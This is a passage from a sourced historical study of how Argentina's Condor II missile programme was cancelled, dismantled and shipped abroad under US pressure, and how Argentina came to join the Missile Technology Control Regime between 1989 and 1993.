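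American diplomats were meanwhile asking for details. At a meeting on 12 September, Paul Maxwell, the science counsellor at the US embassy, told the president of the space commission that no joint satellite would be launched until Argentina had cleared up the matter of the Condor.

On 1 October Menem told Bush at the White House that the programme had been "completely deactivated". A senior State Department official told reporters that Washington believed he was sincere, and the CIA recorded the programme as officially over by November. But Menem could not vouch for the Air Force. On his orders, the Air Force showed a dozen American officials round its sites in January 1991, and they left unconvinced. In February Guido Di Tella, the new foreign minister, told American officials that his government did not know what was happening to the missile and could not guarantee that anyone was destroying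 the parts. The US ambassador, Terence Todman, wrote to the new defence minister, Antonio Erman González, asking for something more concrete than an announcement.

### Forty-three days in 1991

Cavallo had by now moved to the Economy Ministry, and he wanted to destroy the missile and its plant. According to a 1993 study by César Docampo, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative cites, he had concluded that Argentina could not have good relations with Washington or get World Bank help with its debt unless it ended the Condor.

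Di Tella also wanted the missile gone, for foreign policy reasons. His adviser Carlos Escudé had developed a doctrine called "peripheral realism", which in practice meant that Argentina should not clash with the great powers unless it had an important interest at stake. Blinder quotes a memorandum in which Di Tella's chief of staff applied this thinking to the Condor. The chief of staff argued that the missile had been a weapon from the start, and that calling its technology dual-use was no defence, because developers soon have to choose between the military and the peaceful use. He recommended that Argentina build satellites and pay NASA, the Europeans or China to launch them until it could afford its own launcher.

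Missiles and space launchers have more in common than the memorandum's point about dual use implies, but its argument about trust is stronger. According to the memorandum, a country that built weapons of this kind would lose other countries' trust and become isolated, which would set back its technology.

González wanted to keep the plant and use it for space work. He complained that the Americans were offering nothing in return for the missile, not even to buy the Pampa. The Air Force was even more stubborn. Its officers had argued in 1990 that destroying the components would be treason under the military code, a claim the justice minister rejected in a written opinion. The officers also had an advantage over the ministers, because they held the missile parts and the government had no inventory of them.

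The dispute began on 16 April 1991, when Menem met the three ministers at Cavallo's request, and lasted until 28 May. On 4 May the ministers agreed to cancel the missile in time for a visit by González to the United States. The next day González told the press that they had decided nothing and that Menem would have to settle the question. On 6 May González's ministry announced that it had not yet decided whether to deactivate the missile, while Menem said at a ceremony in Buenos Aires that it was already totally deactivated and denied any pressure from the United States or Europe. González then adopted Menem's position and announced the deactivation on television on 9 May.

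The day after the broadcast, Ernesto Crespo said Argentina would become a "banana republic" if it abandoned the missile. Crespo had led the Air Force until 1989 and had told a magazine that he was the one who made the Condor happen. No other officer criticised the president in public. Menem ordered Juliá, Crespo's successor, to punish him, and on 14 May Juliá put Crespo under house arrest for 30 days. Menem could silence a retired commander, but he still did not control the plant at Falda del Carmen. That same month, generals stopped a team of American observers from inspecting it, although he had approved the visit.

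On 17 May Todman told González that the United States would prefer to see the plant destroyed. González refused, but promised that Argentina would adhere to the MTCR. The decree that ended the dispute eleven days later took much the same position as González.

### "Complete and irreversible"

The *Decreto Nacional Nº 995/91* (1991), published in the Boletín Oficial, Argentina's official gazette, on 3 June, is dated 28 May 1991 and bears the names of Menem, González, Di Tella and Cavallo. The Nuclear Threat Initiative gives the May date in one entry but 28 August in another, citing a 1997 conference paper. The May date is correct, and the Boletín Oficial's *Decreto 716/2022* (2022), a decree about an appointment, also uses it when citing decree 995. The August date may come from confusing the decree with Argentina's formal request to join the MTCR, which the Initiative's chronology dates to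 the same day.

Article 8 of the decree dissolved the old space commission. To make the cancellation of the Condor II "complete and irreversible", it ordered officials to deactivate, dismantle, convert or disable every part of the missile, depending on whether the part could serve a peaceful purpose. It also transferred the scientific staff, installations and materials to CONAE, a new civilian space agency that answered directly to the president. The decree therefore made the end of the missile project irreversible but kept together most of what a later rocket programme would need.

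The article does not order anyone to destroy anything. This omission allowed both Cavallo and González to sign, but it also made delay possible. The historian Francisco Corigliano, whom Blinder cites, found that the Air Force and the Defence Ministry took advantage of the omission for the rest of 1991 and all of 1992.

### Money, suppliers, pressure and alignment

Lack of money is a good explanation for why work on the missile stopped. According to Juliá, it had ended work on guidance by September 1989, and Air Force officers told *La Nación* in January 1991 that nobody had worked on the missile for almost a year. In 1993 a senior officer still said that the Air Force had never completed the Condor II because funds ran out, and called the project "a great fraud".

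Lack of money does not fully explain the cancellation, because the government could have closed the plant and waited for better times without dissolving INTESA, handing Falda del Carmen to civilians or calling the decision irreversible. Ministers also had a reason to stress the lack of funds, since it spared them from saying that they had given in to Washington. Menem conceded in April 1990 that he wanted to avoid a confrontation with the Americans, but a year later he denied that they had put any pressure on him.

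An episode in Cavallo's memoir may help show how much money mattered in the decision. Cavallo writes that at a summit in Belgrade in September 1989, the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi told Menem he had supported Menem's election campaign in exchange for a promise to open talks on exporting the missile to Libya. Menem objected that the missile had no guidance system. Gaddafi replied that even an unguided missile would serve him, as long as it worried the Americans. Menem left more determined to end the project as soon as he could.

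If this is accurate, Menem turned away a possible new customer just when the old ones had stopped paying, so lack of money cannot have been the whole reason. However, the story needs caution because the details of the conversation come from Cavallo, who published them in 1997 in a book attacking corruption in Menem's government. A former campaign treasurer had already made the charge about Libyan money.

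American officials later credited export controls and diplomacy with ending the missile as well as delaying it. Robert Walpole, an intelligence official who had followed the Condor at the State Department, told the Senate in 1999 that American efforts and the MTCR had "worked extremely well and put a stop to the program". The former CIA analyst Michael Hardin called the Condor the most successful case of missile non-proliferation. Both men had worked in that field, which may have influenced their assessments.

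The MTCR could affect Argentina, which was not yet a member, mainly by cutting off its suppliers. Their loss fits the events of 1989 closely, since Consen filed for bankruptcy eight days before Menem took office. It fits those of 1991 much less well, because the ministers were then arguing over a plant that Argentina already had, and export controls could not determine what happened to it. The loss of suppliers did make Menem's concession smaller, because Argentina had little prospect of finishing the missile he was giving up.

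American pressure fits the timing of the later events best. Romero announced the freeze a month after the head of the US Air Force pressed Juliá about the Condor. Menem's assurance to Bush came less than three weeks after Maxwell's warning about the satellite, and the ministers' dispute followed Todman's request for something more concrete. The Argentine scholar Anabella Busso also records that American pressure on Argentina's Air Force increased during 1990.

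But Washington had pressed Alfonsín too. In late 1988 the US defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, raised the missile with Alfonsín's defence minister, Horacio Jaunarena, but Alfonsín did not cancel it. Either Washington pushed Menem harder or his government was readier to agree. We cannot tell which by comparing the two presidents, because Alfonsín still had foreign partners for most of his term.

Blinder's *Tecnología misilística y sus usos duales* (2011) argues that powerful states try to keep sensitive technology from weaker ones, and that their pressure succeeded in Argentina once Menem had aligned the country with the United States. Alfonsín made a cruder version of this argument in 1997, when he called the cancellation a useless and unnecessary gesture to satisfy American demands.

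Some of the people Blinder interviewed for his book say Menem gave more than Washington wanted. An Air Force brigadier told him that the Americans opposed proliferation but never asked Argentina to destroy the missile, and that Argentina's own Foreign Ministry had demanded it. Ángel Tello, who had worked on defence under Alfonsín, recalled that Pentagon officials could not understand why Argentina asked for nothing in return.

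These witnesses belonged to the service that lost the missile or to the government that had approved it, and Todman's request of 17 May 1991 contradicts the brigadier, at least about the plant. The witnesses may still be partly right. Cavallo had his own reasons to want the plant destroyed, so some of the hard demands may not have come from Washington.

Alfonsín's foreign minister, Dante Caputo, blamed Britain instead, telling Blinder that it had made the destruction of the Condor a condition for restoring diplomatic relations. Yet the two countries restored relations in February 1990, two months before the freeze and fifteen months before decree 995. If Britain did set such a condition, it must have settled for a private promise. Caputo also said that no American official had mentioned the missile to him in five and a half years, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative records that the US Secretary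 of State, George Shultz, raised the MTCR with him in October 1988.

Judging by the dates, the loss of money and suppliers most likely stopped the missile, and American pressure then led Menem to renounce it formally. His wish to move closer to the West explains why he and Cavallo thought the renunciation was worth a fight with the Air Force. The effects of that wish and of American pressure are hard to separate because Washington had made the Condor a test of whether it could trust the new government.

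### What would settle it

The Air Force's accounts for Falda del Carmen would be the most useful evidence on whether the project stopped for lack of money. If spending collapsed in late 1988 or early 1989, when Iraq and Egypt were leaving the project, the American threats of September 1989 came too late to have caused the halt. If the Air Force kept paying for work until the spring of 1990, the threats become a much better explanation. Either way, a documented Libyan offer that named a sum would weaken the case that the project stopped for lack of money.

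Argentine government papers from July and August 1989 could show whether Menem meant to end the project before he met Bush. An order or plan to end it from those weeks would support the realignment explanation, though it would not rule out earlier American pressure. The remark to *La Nación* also supports that explanation, but Menem had defended the missile only three months before.

The link to debt relief is the least certain part of the story. A brigadier who helped close down the project told Blinder that Argentina had cancelled it in exchange for entry into the Brady Plan, an American scheme to reduce what developing countries owed to foreign banks. Cavallo recalled that the plan was not on the agenda when Baker first raised the missile, though it may have become part of the bargain later. Busso attributes the 1991 improvement in economic relations with the United States to both Cavallo's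 economic programme and the announcement that Argentina would dismantle the missile. An American document that named the Condor as a condition for debt relief would show that there had been a trade. Without one, it remains possible that Cavallo simply judged that creditors would treat Argentina more favourably without the missile.

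## How the missile was dismantled and checked

After decree 995, the Argentine government had to dispose of the missile, but only the Air Force could count its parts. Disposal took more than two years. The United States did most of the checking, and for much of that time it had to guess what was missing.

### A guided tour and a late inventory

American diplomats asked in September 1990 to send technicians to the plant at Falda del Carmen, and a month later the Argentine side concluded that it could not refuse. When the visitors came in January 1991, the Air Force took them to the plant and also to an aircraft factory in Córdoba, a laboratory at San Miguel near Buenos Aires and several launch sites. They saw mobile launchers and the machinery for making solid fuel. Afterwards they sent Argentina a list of what they had not seen. Blinder quotes the list from a 1992 book by the journalist Martín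 Granovsky.

The visitors could not find out where the missile's second stages had been built or what had happened to them. Argentine staff had told them about four systems for steering the rocket by redirecting the exhaust of its first-stage motors, but had not shown them any. The visitors saw one French navigation set, on a component labelled "test element number two", and inferred that there must be others. They asked where each missing item was, including anything Argentina had sent abroad, and who controlled the parts.

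The Americans' hosts had also said that San Miguel's excellent equipment for testing navigation systems was not used for the Condor II. In 2010 a retired brigadier who had run the shutdown told Blinder that one building at San Miguel had been used to work on the missile's guidance. If he was right, the hosts misled the Americans about the technology that most concerned them.

The decree gave the Defence Ministry 30 days to list everything at San Miguel, at Falda del Carmen and at the old space commission's headquarters, so that CONAE could take it over. The Air Force obstructed the count. In August 1991 CONAE's first president, the astronomer Jorge Sahade, said that "no one has talked about destroying anything". According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, CONAE finished an inquiry into the project at the end of the year, and Guido Di Tella told Carlos Menem that the Air Force was unwilling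 to dismantle the missile. Two Argentine journalists reported at the same time that CONAE's leaders had not yet visited the plant, so the inquiry probably included little counting of the equipment there.

On 7 February 1992, seven months after the deadline, Antonio Erman González was still promising an inventory. Four days later he transferred Falda del Carmen to CONAE in a secret ceremony. The brigadier recalled that the government hurried him because the US defence secretary, Dick Cheney, would not come to Argentina otherwise. The brigadier did not know whether this explanation was true. Cheney visited nine days after the ceremony and pressed for an end to the Condor.

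CONAE got only part of the site. According to the brigadier, the Air Force kept the gas plant, the electrical transformer and the INTESA building, and the two sides disagreed over who owned some of the equipment. They settled most of these disputes only after the Air Force got a new commander in 1996.

Without a reliable list, ministers disagreed about whether Argentina still had a missile. In June 1992 a magazine reported that the Air Force was hiding two almost complete Condor IIs. The Defence Ministry denied it, but the Foreign Ministry confirmed that two missiles were still armed and officials had been unable to dismantle them.

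### Why the parts went to Spain

In August 1992 the first stages of 14 missiles were in storage at Falda del Carmen, and the government had no plan for destroying them. If it blew them up on site, a million people in nearby Córdoba, a stronghold of Raúl Alfonsín's party, would hear the explosions. Andrés Cisneros, a senior Foreign Ministry official at the time, told Blinder that the Americans wanted to flatten the missiles with a road roller or drop them in the sea, and film it. Argentina refused because it saw this as a humiliation.

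Leaving the motors where they were was dangerous too. Solid-fuel motors need a controlled atmosphere, and workers have to turn them regularly. The brigadier called these motors a time bomb, saying that nobody had looked after them for about three years and that ingredients seeping out of the propellant had made them highly unstable.

Argentina began talks with Spain in April 1992. Spain's aerospace institute, INTA, was developing a small satellite launcher called Capricornio, and its technicians toured the workshops at Falda del Carmen in September. *Missile Developments* (1994), a digest of press reports in the *Nonproliferation Review*, records that Spain was interested in the Condor's solid fuel and steerable nozzle. In December the American and Spanish ambassadors met Argentine ministers to arrange the shipment of "recyclable" parts for peaceful purposes.

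This let Menem's government present the missile's disposal as space cooperation, but the cooperation may never have been serious. The brigadier said that officials had invented a grand agreement with Spain to save face and never carried it out. Blinder could not verify that such an agreement existed. An Argentine diplomat told him that France had pressed to keep the technology out of Spanish hands, and that American officials had asked, before the ship reached Spain, for the cargo to go on to the United States. Spain's technical interest seems genuine, but the United States had more influence over where the parts ended up.

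### Fourteen motors and an uncertain number of airframes

The motors travelled secretly from Córdoba to the Puerto Belgrano naval base. They were moved slowly because a violent shock might have caused them to overheat. A transport ship, the *Bahía San Blas*, then took them to Rota, a Spanish naval base that the US Navy also uses. The Nuclear Threat Initiative dates the departure to 10 January 1993 and the arrival to 29 January. *Missile Developments* gives 8 February as the planned shipping date, but it cites a Spanish newspaper article of 7 January, so the month may be wrong.

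Most reports agree on 14 motors, the same number that had been in storage the previous August, although one of Blinder's anonymous diplomats remembered 13. They disagree about the number of airframes, the missile's outer bodies. The figure of 30 comes from the Spanish article, which appeared before the ship sailed and described what Argentina intended to send. The figure of 17 comes from accounts of what arrived, which also list two scale models and other components, so it is the better figure for the cargo. It doesn't show whether the other 13 airframes stayed in Argentina or had never existed.

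The discrepancy matters because in May 1991 the Defence Ministry had denied a report that Argentina had, or could easily assemble, up to 30 missiles. Thirty airframes would have given that report some support, although an airframe is only the missile's shell, without a motor or guidance system.

The brigadier was proud of how little the Air Force had given up. When the motors left, he and a colleague opened a bottle of champagne. He said the motors belonged to INTESA, which had made them for the Egyptian contract. His claim is plausible, because Argentina had delivered only some of the motors it owed Egypt. But the cargo included the only large stock of finished first stages reported in Argentina.

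González said on 4 March that Spanish experts had checked the cargo during loading. He said the purpose was to find out whether the parts had peaceful uses, and he could not confirm that any had gone on to the United States. Three days earlier the US ambassador, Terence Todman, had told Juliá that the parts were already there. The plan was to destroy them, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative records no date or witness for the destruction. Argentina could no longer recover the motors, but other countries had to rely on the American government's account of what happened to them next.

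### The guidance systems

American officials had known since 1992 that some of the missile's French-made guidance systems were missing. They suspected that the systems had gone to Iraq or that Air Force officers were hiding them. In February 1993 Todman gave Argentina a "non-paper", an unsigned note with no official standing, asking for the guidance computers and their software. The Foreign Ministry cut two paragraphs, including one that thanked Argentina for what it had already done, so two versions circulated in Buenos Aires. The brigadier said the ministry regularly edited such notes and passed on only the demands. The editing probably made Washington seem harsher to the Air Force than it was.

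Juliá told Todman on 1 March that the missile was no longer his responsibility and that the Condor II had never had a computerised guidance system. González also denied that Argentina had ever had the "intelligent warhead" that Todman listed as missing. A news agency then reported that the guidance system had gone to INTA in 1991, before the talks with Spain began.

Events in September disproved Juliá's denial and showed that the news agency's story was at best incomplete. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Argentina Abolishes Missile Program With Iraq*, hard-line Air Force officers had been withholding parts. After much American pressure, the government obtained the parts and shipped them to Spain in the middle of the month. The shipment included two electronic guidance systems, three computers, launching devices and a tower.

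A change of command seems to have helped. Juliá left his post in July, and the brigadier said that he, Juliá and the new commander, Juan Paulik, had agreed to divide the handover between the two commanders so that Juliá would not appear to have hidden the parts and Paulik would not appear to have surrendered them. The brigadier finished the handover on 4 October.

His date helps sort out the conflicting reports of the last shipment. The Nuclear Threat Initiative variously dates it to 2 September, mid-September and 27 September. The first is the date of a news report whose headline said the parts would leave in October, and the other two may refer to separate cargoes. Decree 1903 of 1993 authorised exports of Condor parts to Spain, and Argentina invited MTCR members to examine the contents. Argentina numbers its decrees in order through the year, and decree 995 of 1991 came in late May, so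 decree 1903 probably covered the September parts and not the motors.

### The X-ray machine, the grinder and the mixer

Oscar Camilión, who had become defence minister in April, said in September that the dismantling was "all finished". American officials disagreed, because they were still waiting for drawings and software, and for three pieces of equipment at Falda del Carmen: a sophisticated X-ray machine, a solid-fuel grinder and a mixer.

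These machines mattered more than another airframe would have. The grinder sets the particle size of the solid ingredients, which affects how fast the propellant burns. X-rays reveal cracks and bubbles that can make a finished motor burn too fast and explode. Space launcher motors need the same equipment, so inspecting the machines could not show whether Argentina meant to build a launcher or a missile.

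Argentina wanted to mothball the equipment until it knew whether the plant could do civilian work. In June, Camilión had also reportedly assured opposition legislators that the plant would survive and continue to employ people from the Condor project. Members of Alfonsín's party had argued in March that Argentina had a sovereign right to a solid-fuel factory and should keep it under international safeguards. This was a serious proposal, but no international body existed to carry it out, since the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected nuclear plants and the MTCR did not conduct inspections.

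The United States replied that the machines were on the list of items Argentina was to give up. It also had a claim to be consulted about the mixers because they were reportedly American-made, like those Argentina had bought in 1983.

How the quarrel ended is unclear. *Ballistic, Cruise Missile, and Missile Defense Systems* (1994), a digest covering the period up to January 1994, still lists the equipment as undelivered, but its entry relies on the September newspaper report, not later evidence. Argentina joined the MTCR in November. Either it agreed to give up the machines within about two months, or Washington decided that they were not a good enough reason to keep Argentina out. A foreign official monitoring the process had already told the Los Angeles Times that there might be "a carcass and a few pieces here and there" but that the programme was dead. That belief would have made it easier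 to compromise over a mixer.

### Who checked, and by what right

No treaty obliged Argentina to admit foreign inspectors to its plant or to answer their questions. Americans visited in January 1991 because Menem ordered the Air Force to let them in, but those who came in May 1991 went home after generals refused them entry. George Bush sent missile experts to Falda del Carmen again in November 1992. Spanish officials watched the loading. Other MTCR members helped with the disposal, and the brigadier remembered inspectors from Germany, France, Italy and the United States. He called them MTCR inspectors, but they could only have represented their own governments.

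Confidence in Argentina's word therefore depended on Menem's ability to make the Air Force obey and on Argentina's need for American support to join the regime. American intelligence was a further, imperfect check. The brigadier described a dispute over a control cabin that the Americans believed Argentina was hiding. They produced a photograph of a roof with a covered hole and said the cabin was there. When his men looked, they found part of an electricity generator. He suspected the American analysts of prolonging the affair to keep their jobs. A simpler explanation is that the Air Force had hidden other things, so the Americans had little reason to believe what it said about the cabin.

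After the Gulf War, the UN Special Commission used its legal authority to search Iraq for banned weapons. According to a UN report on the commission's work in late 1993, that authority came from section C of Security Council resolution 687, which bound Iraq whether it agreed or not.

### Motors in Iraq, plants abroad and knowledge at home

The commission found two motors in Iraq whose serial numbers matched those of motors made at Falda del Carmen. It also found three plants identical to the Argentine ones. It concluded that Iraq's Badr-2000 missile was a "technical derivation" of the Condor II. The Nuclear Threat Initiative dates these finds to August 1993, but *Missile Developments* cites press reports from March and April of that year of Condor components in Iraq.

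Argentina's Defence Ministry confirmed that the motors were Argentine and had reached Iraq through Egypt before the Gulf War. It also confirmed that the factories in Egypt and Iraq matched the one at Falda del Carmen. Camilión denied that Argentina had transferred its own technology to Iraq, saying the technology was "fundamentally German". This was a fair point about the plants' design, but the motors had come from an Argentine factory.

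The brigadier told Blinder that the motors in Iraq were dummies, with powdered sugar in place of the oxidiser. Another interviewee had heard a similar story about missiles in Egypt filled with sawdust. Both stories are second-hand at best. Even if the motors were dummies, Iraqi engineers could have learned a good deal about the design from the casings.

No one accounted for all the motors Argentina had exported. Camilión said 14 had gone to Egypt and that he did not know whether they had stayed there. The earlier record of deliveries shows 12, but the two figures would agree if he was including two of the test motors in the contract. In either case, at least ten motors were outside Argentina's control and beyond the reach of the commission, whose powers applied only to Iraq.

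Egypt also kept its plant. In 2000 *Jane's Defence Weekly* reported that Israeli and American intelligence sources believed Egypt had passed Condor technology to North Korea. A year later another publication reported that Egypt was still developing a 900 km version of the missile. The same journalist, Steve Rodan, wrote both reports and relied on unnamed sources, so they are weak evidence. But dismantling the missile in Argentina could not have prevented Egypt from doing either.

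Some of Blinder's interviewees said that much had stayed in Argentina as well. The brigadier said some pieces were in a vault at the state-owned Banco Nación. Another brigadier claimed that the drawings and materials were all safe and that Argentina could start again. Cisneros said the Defence Ministry had the plans. The officers had reason to boast about outwitting the Americans, and nobody has produced the pieces in the vault. The claim about the drawings is more credible, since the Americans were still asking for some of them in September 1993.

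The brigadier said the engineers had learned everything about solid propellant from their foreign partners, but not guidance and control. That matches the state of the missile in 1989. The United States asked for the names of the scientists who had worked on the project, but according to Félix Menicocci, a diplomat who worked on the shutdown, Argentina never handed them over.

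## What Argentina received and how it was admitted to the regime

Argentina asked to join the MTCR in August 1991 and became a member in November 1993. In those 27 months it introduced export controls, shipped most of the missile abroad and gained access to American technology it could not buy before. Only some of what it received was part of a bargain over the Condor II. Nearly all of the benefits came from the United States, since the MTCR had little to offer except membership.

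The table puts the main steps and benefits in order. Most of the dates come from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's chronology and from Ozga.

| Date | Steps towards ending the missile and joining | What Argentina received |
|---|---|---|
| February 1989 | | First US arms sale in 12 years |
| September 1989 | Menem says in public that the missile will continue | US threat to withhold credits and assistance |
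| November 1989 | | US Congress repeals the ban on arms sales |
| April 1990 | Government announces a freeze | |
| September 1990 | Cavallo promises not to export missile technology | US refuses to launch a joint satellite until Argentina settles the Condor question |
| May 1991 | Decree 995 cancels the missile | Talks with NASA on the SAC-B satellite, a week before the decree |
| August 1991 | Formal request to join the MTCR | NASA agreements; offer of US trade finance |
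| November 1991 | Request for an invitation to the next plenary | US support for an IMF loan |
| April 1992 | Decree 603 on exports; visit by an MTCR mission | |
| May 1992 | | Argentina announces purchase of A-4 aircraft |
| June–July 1992 | Oslo plenary does not admit Argentina | Members approve decree 603 |
| January 1993 | Motors leave for Spain | |
| February 1993 | Argentina accepts controls on technology it buys or develops | Memorandum on computers, nuclear technology and guidance systems |
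| March 1993 | US backs the application | Conditional invitation to join |
| April 1993 | | Germany eases its export controls |
| September 1993 | Guidance systems leave for Spain | |
| November 1993 | | Membership |

### The joint satellite

The joint satellite was the benefit most clearly tied to the Condor. At a meeting in September 1990, Paul Maxwell of the US embassy threatened to withhold the satellite's launch and called a definitive answer on the Condor "an unavoidable condition for proceeding with bilateral space cooperation".

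This was conditionality in a strict sense, because Maxwell named both a benefit his government controlled and what Argentina had to do to get it. The threat was credible, since Argentina had no launcher of its own and the United States would lose almost nothing by refusing a launch. Maxwell also made the threat to the right person. The Air Force commodore who chaired the meeting ran the space commission, so he stood to lose the satellite if his own service kept the missile.

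That same month Domingo Cavallo verbally agreed with Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior State Department official, that Argentina would not export missile technology and would be open about its own missile work. In February 1991 Secretary of State James Baker agreed to consider a joint space project that would reuse the Condor's technology.

NASA representatives then negotiated a memorandum on the satellite in Buenos Aires from 21 to 23 May, just before Carlos Menem signed decree 995. In August, CONAE and NASA signed a general agreement on space cooperation and a specific one on SAC-B, a satellite for studying the Sun and other astronomical objects. SAC-B was probably the satellite Maxwell had meant.

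The United States did not yet have its definitive answer when NASA signed. On 26 August 1991 Pentagon officials said that Argentina was still developing the missile, and nobody outside the Air Force had counted the parts. The decree seems to have been enough for the United States to go ahead. Signing early carried little risk, because it could still refuse to launch the satellite if Argentina broke its word. NASA launched SAC-B in November 1996, three years after Argentina had joined the MTCR. The satellite reached orbit, but a power failure in the launcher's third stage made it useless after a few orbits.

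### Decree 603

Argentina announced in May 1991 that it would follow the MTCR guidelines, then asked the members what regulations it needed. This led to decree 603 of 9 April 1992. Menem explained the decree in a statement that the International Atomic Energy Agency circulated to its member states as *Declaration of the Government of Argentina Regime for Sensitive Exports* (1992).

The decree required a licence for exports of nuclear and missile technology and of chemicals that could be used in weapons. It adopted the MTCR's list of controlled items. As a general rule, officials were to refuse any export that might contribute to a missile, including exports for another country's satellite launcher. Exporters also needed a licence for unlisted goods if they knew or suspected that the buyer wanted them for weapons of mass destruction.

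Under one provision, the government would not normally allow state employees to work on such weapons projects abroad, and it would discourage private citizens from doing so. This mattered because the Condor's engineers knew how to make large solid-fuel motors and their project had just ended; but those who left state employment would only be discouraged from such work, not barred from it.

The United Nations' *Outline of the sensitive and military equipment control regime* (1995), a working paper by Argentina, describes the licensing procedure. An exporter applies to a commission of the defence, foreign and economy ministers and a technical agency. The agency gives its opinion, the ministers' representatives decide, and customs receives a copy of any licence. If the representatives disagree, three higher-ranking officials decide, though this had never been necessary by May 1995.

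CONAE was the technical agency for missile technology. It had the expertise, but it had also inherited the Condor's plant and staff, so it could end up advising on exports of its own technology. The ministers' votes gave some protection against this. The government also had to report regularly to Congress on the licences it granted and refused.

In his statement, Menem said the measure "should help extend markedly the access we have to high-level technology". The controls have lasted, and CONCESYMB, the commission that decree 603 created, still refers exporters to the decree in its guide, the *Instructivo* (2025).

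### Approval in Oslo, an invitation in Canberra

The MTCR sent a mission to Argentina in April 1992 to assess the new controls. Its four members came from the United States, France, Japan and Norway. They reported to the plenary meeting in Oslo that summer, and Ozga says the response was positive. Argentina had promised to "fight" for admission at that meeting, but the MTCR countries did not admit it. In July the French embassy in Buenos Aires passed on those countries' approval of decree 603 and their wish to continue the dialogue.

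The missile was the most likely reason for the delay, though neither Ozga nor the Nuclear Threat Initiative gives one. The mission had examined Argentina's export controls and found little wrong with them. Ireland, which made no complete missiles or other Category I items, joined during the same plenary, while Argentina still had its finished motors and, according to its Foreign Ministry, two armed missiles.

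The next plenary met in Canberra from 8 to 11 March 1993, after the motors had left for Spain. This time the United States backed Argentina. According to Ozga, an agreement to let Americans inspect the missile plant had strengthened the application. The members invited Argentina to join on condition that it gave up its Condor equipment. They gave Hungary similar terms, requiring it to destroy its Scud missiles. The condition therefore applied to weapons a candidate already had, whether it had made or bought them.

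The invitation gave Washington a further hold on Argentina during the search for the missing guidance systems. In September 1993 the Los Angeles Times described an American offer to sponsor Argentina's membership if it handed over all the sensitive Condor material. Argentina and Hungary finally took their seats at the plenary in Interlaken, Switzerland, which opened on 29 November. (The Nuclear Threat Initiative dates Argentina's invitation to Interlaken to November 1992, which is probably a year too early.)

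### The memorandum of February 1993

The most valuable document Argentina obtained was a nine-page memorandum of understanding with the United States, signed in Buenos Aires on 12 February 1993. Its title, as recorded in Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith's *Executive Agreements Database*, gives its subject as the "transfer and protection of strategic technology". The U.S. State Department later published the text as *Technology transfer* (1999) in an official series for treaties and other international acts. Argentina's access to technology therefore depended on a formal agreement with one government.

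The memorandum allowed Argentina to buy advanced computers, nuclear technology and aeronautical guidance systems from the United States. The guidance systems were a striking inclusion, because the Condor had never had a working one. In return, Argentina accepted controls on technology it bought from the United States or developed itself. *Missile Developments* notes that Washington had never before persuaded a Latin American country to limit its exports of nuclear, missile, chemical and biological warfare technology. An unnamed American official said the agreement showed that Washington thought Argentina "reliable and responsible" with dangerous technology.

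On paper, Argentina accepted export controls in return for access, but the Condor was almost certainly part of the bargain too. The memorandum came two weeks after the motors reached Spain, and according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's overview, the United States transferred technology in steps that matched Argentina's progress in destroying the missile.

Although Argentina had permission to buy, the United States was not obliged to sell. Seven months later, the Los Angeles Times reported that Argentina still wanted the right to buy militarily sensitive technology in return for dismantling the Condor. The defence minister, Oscar Camilión, mentioned satellites, telecommunications equipment and supercomputers. He admitted that Argentina did not yet need them urgently, but expected it to by the end of the decade. American companies stood to gain a new market, so the concession also had benefits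 for the United States.

Argentina was making nuclear commitments at the same time. The Federation of American Scientists records that in 1992 Argentina and Brazil set up an agency to inspect each other's nuclear facilities and signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. On 24 March 1993 the Argentine Senate ratified the treaty that bans nuclear weapons from Latin America. A foreign official told the Los Angeles Times that Argentina would gain access to sensitive technology both because it had ended the Condor and because it had accepted nuclear safeguards. The memorandum therefore should not be counted only as a reward for giving up the missile. Argentina and the United States also needed a separate agreement on nuclear trade, which they concluded only after Argentina joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995.

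Germany rewarded the same combination of policies on 19 April 1993 by taking Argentina off its "H" list of countries subject to special export controls. Argentina had been on the list because of its missile projects, its lack of an export-control agency and its failure to ratify the Latin American nuclear treaty. By the time it was removed, Argentina had an export-control agency and was well on the way to resolving the other two problems.

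### Aircraft and loans

The link to the Condor is weaker for weapons sales. The United States stopped supplying Argentina's armed forces in 1977 because of the military government's human rights abuses. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Ends Argentine Arms Embargo* reported that the embargo ended with a $13 million sale of spare parts for helicopters and troop carriers. The sale came in February 1989, when Alfonsín was still president and the Condor was still under development. Congress repealed the underlying ban that November, five months before the freeze, so the end of the embargo cannot have been a reward for cancelling the missile.

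On 1 May 1992 the head of the Air Force, José Juliá, announced that Argentina would buy 40 American A-4 Skyhawk attack jets. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's overview counts work on aircraft among the transfers that accompanied the Condor's destruction. But no American official is on record as making the sale depend on Argentina giving up the missile. The purchase may have helped to placate an Air Force that was losing its main project and still holding back parts of it.

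If the jets were a reward, they arrived late. Busso writes in *La relacion bilateral con los Estados Unidos*, a study of relations with Washington under Menem, that Menem complained about the delay when he met Bill Clinton in June 1993. Menem blamed British opposition to the sale. Lockheed's contract to refurbish the aircraft in Córdoba dates from July 1994, eight months after Argentina's admission. Argentina had originally sought a different aircraft deal, in which Washington would buy its Pampa trainer, and Camilión was still promoting that plane in June 1993.

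Financial help is harder still to connect to the Condor. The most concrete support Busso identifies is that the United States backed Argentina's entry into the Brady Plan and voted for its loan requests at international lenders. In August 1991 the Eximbank, the US government's export credit agency, offered medium-term finance for Argentine trade. That November the United States supported Argentina's request for an IMF loan.

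American officials used economic threats over the missile, including Nancy Doran's warning of September 1989. Busso writes that the ambassador, Terence Todman, applied severe "linkage" policies, which make progress on one issue depend on concessions on another. But Todman had two main goals, ending the Condor and getting a new law on drug patents that American companies wanted.

The United States also had purely economic reasons to help. On a visit in March 1990, Vice-President Dan Quayle said the country was ready to be a "full partner" once Argentina had carried out its economic reforms. Busso concludes that the economic benefits of alignment were modest and that much of the improvement came from Argentina's own stabilisation policy.

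American law also did not yet appear to link missiles to loans in any general way. In August 1992 Senator Joseph Biden introduced a bill to make American directors at the World Bank and similar lenders vote against loans to countries that breached the MTCR or other non-proliferation regimes. He would hardly have needed the bill if such a rule had already existed. Cancelling the missile probably made it easier for Argentina to get American support for its loans, but there is no good evidence that the United States required the cancellation in exchange.

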